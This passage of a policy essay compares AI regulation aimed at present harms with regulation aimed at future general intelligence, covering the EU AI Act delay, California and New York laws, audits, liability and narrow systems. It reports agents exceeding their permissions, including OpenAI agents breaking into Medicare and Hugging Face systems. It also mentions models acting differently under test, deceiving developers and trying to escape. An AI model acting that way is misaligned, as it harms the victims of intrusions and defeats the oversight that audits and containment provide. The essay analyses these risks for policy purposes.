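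Recital 40 of the Omnibus says the delay happened because technical standards and guidance were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities. A standard might specify how a company should test a system's accuracy. Without one, a company has to guess what will satisfy an inspector, which raises its costs. None of the 47 recitals gives concern about advanced AI as a reason for the delay, although it looks like a case of future risks pushing aside present ones.

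The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) likewise cites competitiveness and the cost to businesses. It estimates that the whole package would save about €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description is hard to accept for the delay, because job applicants whom a biased tool rejects in 2027 lose a protection they would otherwise have had.

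Official texts record only the reasons institutions are willing to give, and work on general-purpose models could also have caused some of the delay by occupying the Commission's staff. By November 2025 the Commission had a code of practice for general-purpose models, while its guidelines on high-risk systems were still in preparation. However, the standards come from separate European standards bodies, and national governments were responsible for the missing authorities, so dropping the rules for general-purpose models would not have fixed either problem. Those rules could start on time largely because the Commission enforces them itself.

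The delay may last beyond the headline dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are further copies of the same model. The software firm could therefore launch its hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Until then, a government could in principle run an older benefits model like the Dutch one without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though other laws, such as those on discrimination, would still apply.

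The Omnibus also strengthened some protections against present harms. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban would probably cover an app like the one schoolchildren used in Almendralejo.

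A second change makes bias easier to detect. Checking whether a tool gives one ethnic group lower scores requires knowing the ethnicity of the people it scored, and data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus lets more companies use it for this purpose, under strict conditions, though many of them are still not required to check.

### American measures

In 2025, California's legislature passed bills of both kinds. SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. SB 53 required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September and vetoed SB 7 in October.

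When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he objected that its notice requirements were too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. In the same month he signed a law addressing harm to children who already use companion chatbots, so the veto is not good evidence that concern about catastrophic risks had displaced concern about present ones. Supporters of the limit on AI-only firing tried again to pass it in 2026.

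New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. New York's law will require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, so the law did not apply to the break-ins of summer 2026.

A reporting deadline helps only if the law defines the right events as incidents. Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI took weeks to report, injured nobody. It might not qualify unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers. A law written for catastrophes can therefore leave out smaller failures that would warn of one.

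The federal government chose a voluntary accord, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

These measures mostly affect different companies. A limit on firing workers by AI alone applies to employers whether their software is a simple formula or the latest language model, while frontier laws apply to a handful of developers, so complying with one kind of law takes few resources from complying with the other. Legislators might tire of passing AI laws, or companies might accept a frontier law in the hope of avoiding stricter rules on use, but California's record in 2025 does not clearly show either.

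### Which measures serve both concerns

Some measures help with both present harms and a future transition to general intelligence. The ratings below are judgements, and several depend on how a government or company carries out the measure.

| Measure | Value against present harms | Value in a future transition |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High: victims can respond, and others can fix the same weakness | High, if reports include near misses |
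| Independent audit | High where the system has a clear purpose | Moderate: auditors may not know what to test for |
| Computer security | High: it protects accounts and personal data | High: it makes models harder to steal and agents easier to contain |
| Liability | High where victims can identify the cause | Low for losses larger than a company can pay |
| Alignment research | Moderate: it could keep agents within their permission | High, if the methods work on more capable systems |
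| Bias testing | High for hiring, benefits and policing | Low |
| Emergency planning | Moderate: it speeds up the response to attacks and failures | High |

Bias testing is the clearest example of a measure that mostly addresses present systems. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, and American regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign. This test works because people already know which groups and which outcome to compare. No similar ratio would show whether an agent was about to break into another company's computers. Bias testing is still needed, and preparing for general intelligence will not provide it as a by-product.

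An audit of a hiring tool can use the same kind of comparison, but an auditor of a general-purpose model has to choose from an enormous number of possible tests. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Passing an audit is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a general-purpose model than for a single-purpose tool. Audits of general-purpose models are still worthwhile, because an outsider has less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result.

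Security probably serves both concerns best. If a company gives an agent only the passwords it needs and blocks its access to the wider internet, this limits the damage whether the agent makes a mistake today or a much more capable one tries to escape later. The same controls also protect against ordinary thieves, but more capable systems will need stronger ones.

Liability works less well as the possible loss grows, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a $100 million precaution would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage. Society should want the company to take it, because it prevents $1 billion of expected damage. But if the company is worth $50 billion, the precaution saves it only $50 million on average, half of what it costs, so a company that considers only its own money will not take it. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized losses,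 but no insurer could cover the largest, so governments have to require precautions against those directly.

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is useful now because AI agents already take actions they were not permitted to take. Its value for future systems is less certain, because a method that relies on people checking an agent's actions may fail once the agent takes actions that nobody can understand. Researchers who want their methods to work for both present and future systems should therefore test them on tasks that human overseers find too difficult to judge alone.

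### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can agree on measures that reduce both risks without first settling which is greater. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. For example, the people who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights but disagreed about where rights come from.

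Some AI policy researchers have proposed that people who disagree about present and future risks work together on policies they both support, even if their reasons differ. Both sides might support limits on military AI, one because current weapons could kill civilians and the other because armed forces might lose control of later ones. Both might also support rules against AI-generated disinformation, since a society that cannot establish basic facts will struggle with elections now and with an AI emergency later. Politicians may listen more readily to a joint proposal than to two groups that publicly attack each other.

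The main weakness of such agreements is that they can break down over details. Someone worried about present harms may want companies to report every case of discrimination and compensate the victims, while someone worried about loss of control may want near misses reported within hours. Both will say they support "incident reporting". If they agree only on that phrase, officials still have to decide what companies report, and the original disagreement returns.

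The two sides may also agree too early. If they settle quickly on a modest audit rule, they may stop the discussion that would have led them to a better one. This matters more when the rule sets up a large agency or commits a country to a treaty than when a government can easily revise it.

An agreement can also break down when one side's measures become inconvenient. The AI Act addressed both concerns, but that did not protect its high-risk rules from delay when the standards were late. Campaigners who join forces to pass a law therefore also need to agree on how to respond if a government later proposes to postpone half of it.

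### Building narrow systems instead of general ones

A more ambitious way to serve both concerns is to avoid building general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes a future in which AI consists of many separate services. One might design a drug, another predict its side effects, and a third check their work for mistakes. Each service gets a limited task and limited resources, and stops when it has delivered a result. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services, but none would need broad goals of its own.

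The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants laws to steer developers in this direction. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a system with only one or two of these is much safer. He would accept a highly intelligent protein-design program, or a broad chatbot that acts only when asked. He proposes capping the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and also limiting how fast a system can run. Developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for damage even if nobody could prove they were careless.

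Narrow systems do have an advantage in safety testing. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) note in *Just aware enough* that specialised systems are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because they have a limited scope and clear standards of performance. Testing quickly gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. An agent that can choose from 20 actions at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, and a million tests would cover one in ten million of them. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since many sequences would be harmless or nearly identical, but an interview scheduler with a few permitted actions is plainly easier to check.

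Narrow systems are easier to check, but they can still be unsafe, as the Dutch benefits model and the trading programs in the flash crash were. A rule that favoured narrow systems would not restrict biological design tools, which are also narrow, and might encourage companies to build more of them. It would need to be accompanied by separate controls on systems that specialise in dangerous fields.

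Commercial pressure is a serious obstacle to restricting AI to specialised systems. A company would often rather buy one system that can handle a whole job than ten that its staff have to coordinate. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will tend to outperform systems that only give advice, because agents can act faster than people and learn from the results. Specialised systems can be much cheaper to run, so they should remain in use for many repetitive jobs. But even Ultra-CC, the specialised programming-contest system, started as a general-purpose model. If the best way to build a specialised system is to train a general model first, a ban on general models would also make specialised systems worse.

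Aguirre answers that laws can change what is profitable, and liability might do so for ordinary losses. The cap on training, however, would become less effective as training methods improve. A cap of 10²⁷ operations already allows 100 times as much training computation as the EU's threshold for extra duties. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then after a little over four years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what 10²⁹ would have achieved at the start. At the tenfold rate in the newer estimate they list, this would take two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and companies would have a strong reason to resist each time.

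A collection of narrow services can also become a general agent even if nobody set out to build one. If one program makes plans and can call on others to search the web, write code and send emails, the combination can pursue a goal across many kinds of task. Drexler's services avoid this only if someone limits what each service may ask the others to do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also meant to work separately. Simpler services might be easier to keep apart than those general-purpose models, but the case shows that labelling components as separate is not enough.

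Autonomy is also easy to add later. A developer could sell a broad model that only answers questions, and a customer could then write software that feeds each answer back to the model with an instruction to continue. Rules that apply only when a developer trains or sells a model would not cover this step, so regulation also has to cover how customers connect models and what they allow the models to do.

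A complete switch to narrow systems is therefore unlikely without strong international enforcement. A weaker rule is more practical. Where a specialised tool does a job well enough, a hospital or government department should prefer it, and anyone who wants to use a general agent should have to explain why the job needs one and how they will limit its access. That rule would have some value now by reducing the number of agents with more access than they need, and it does not depend on a forecast of when general intelligence will arrive.
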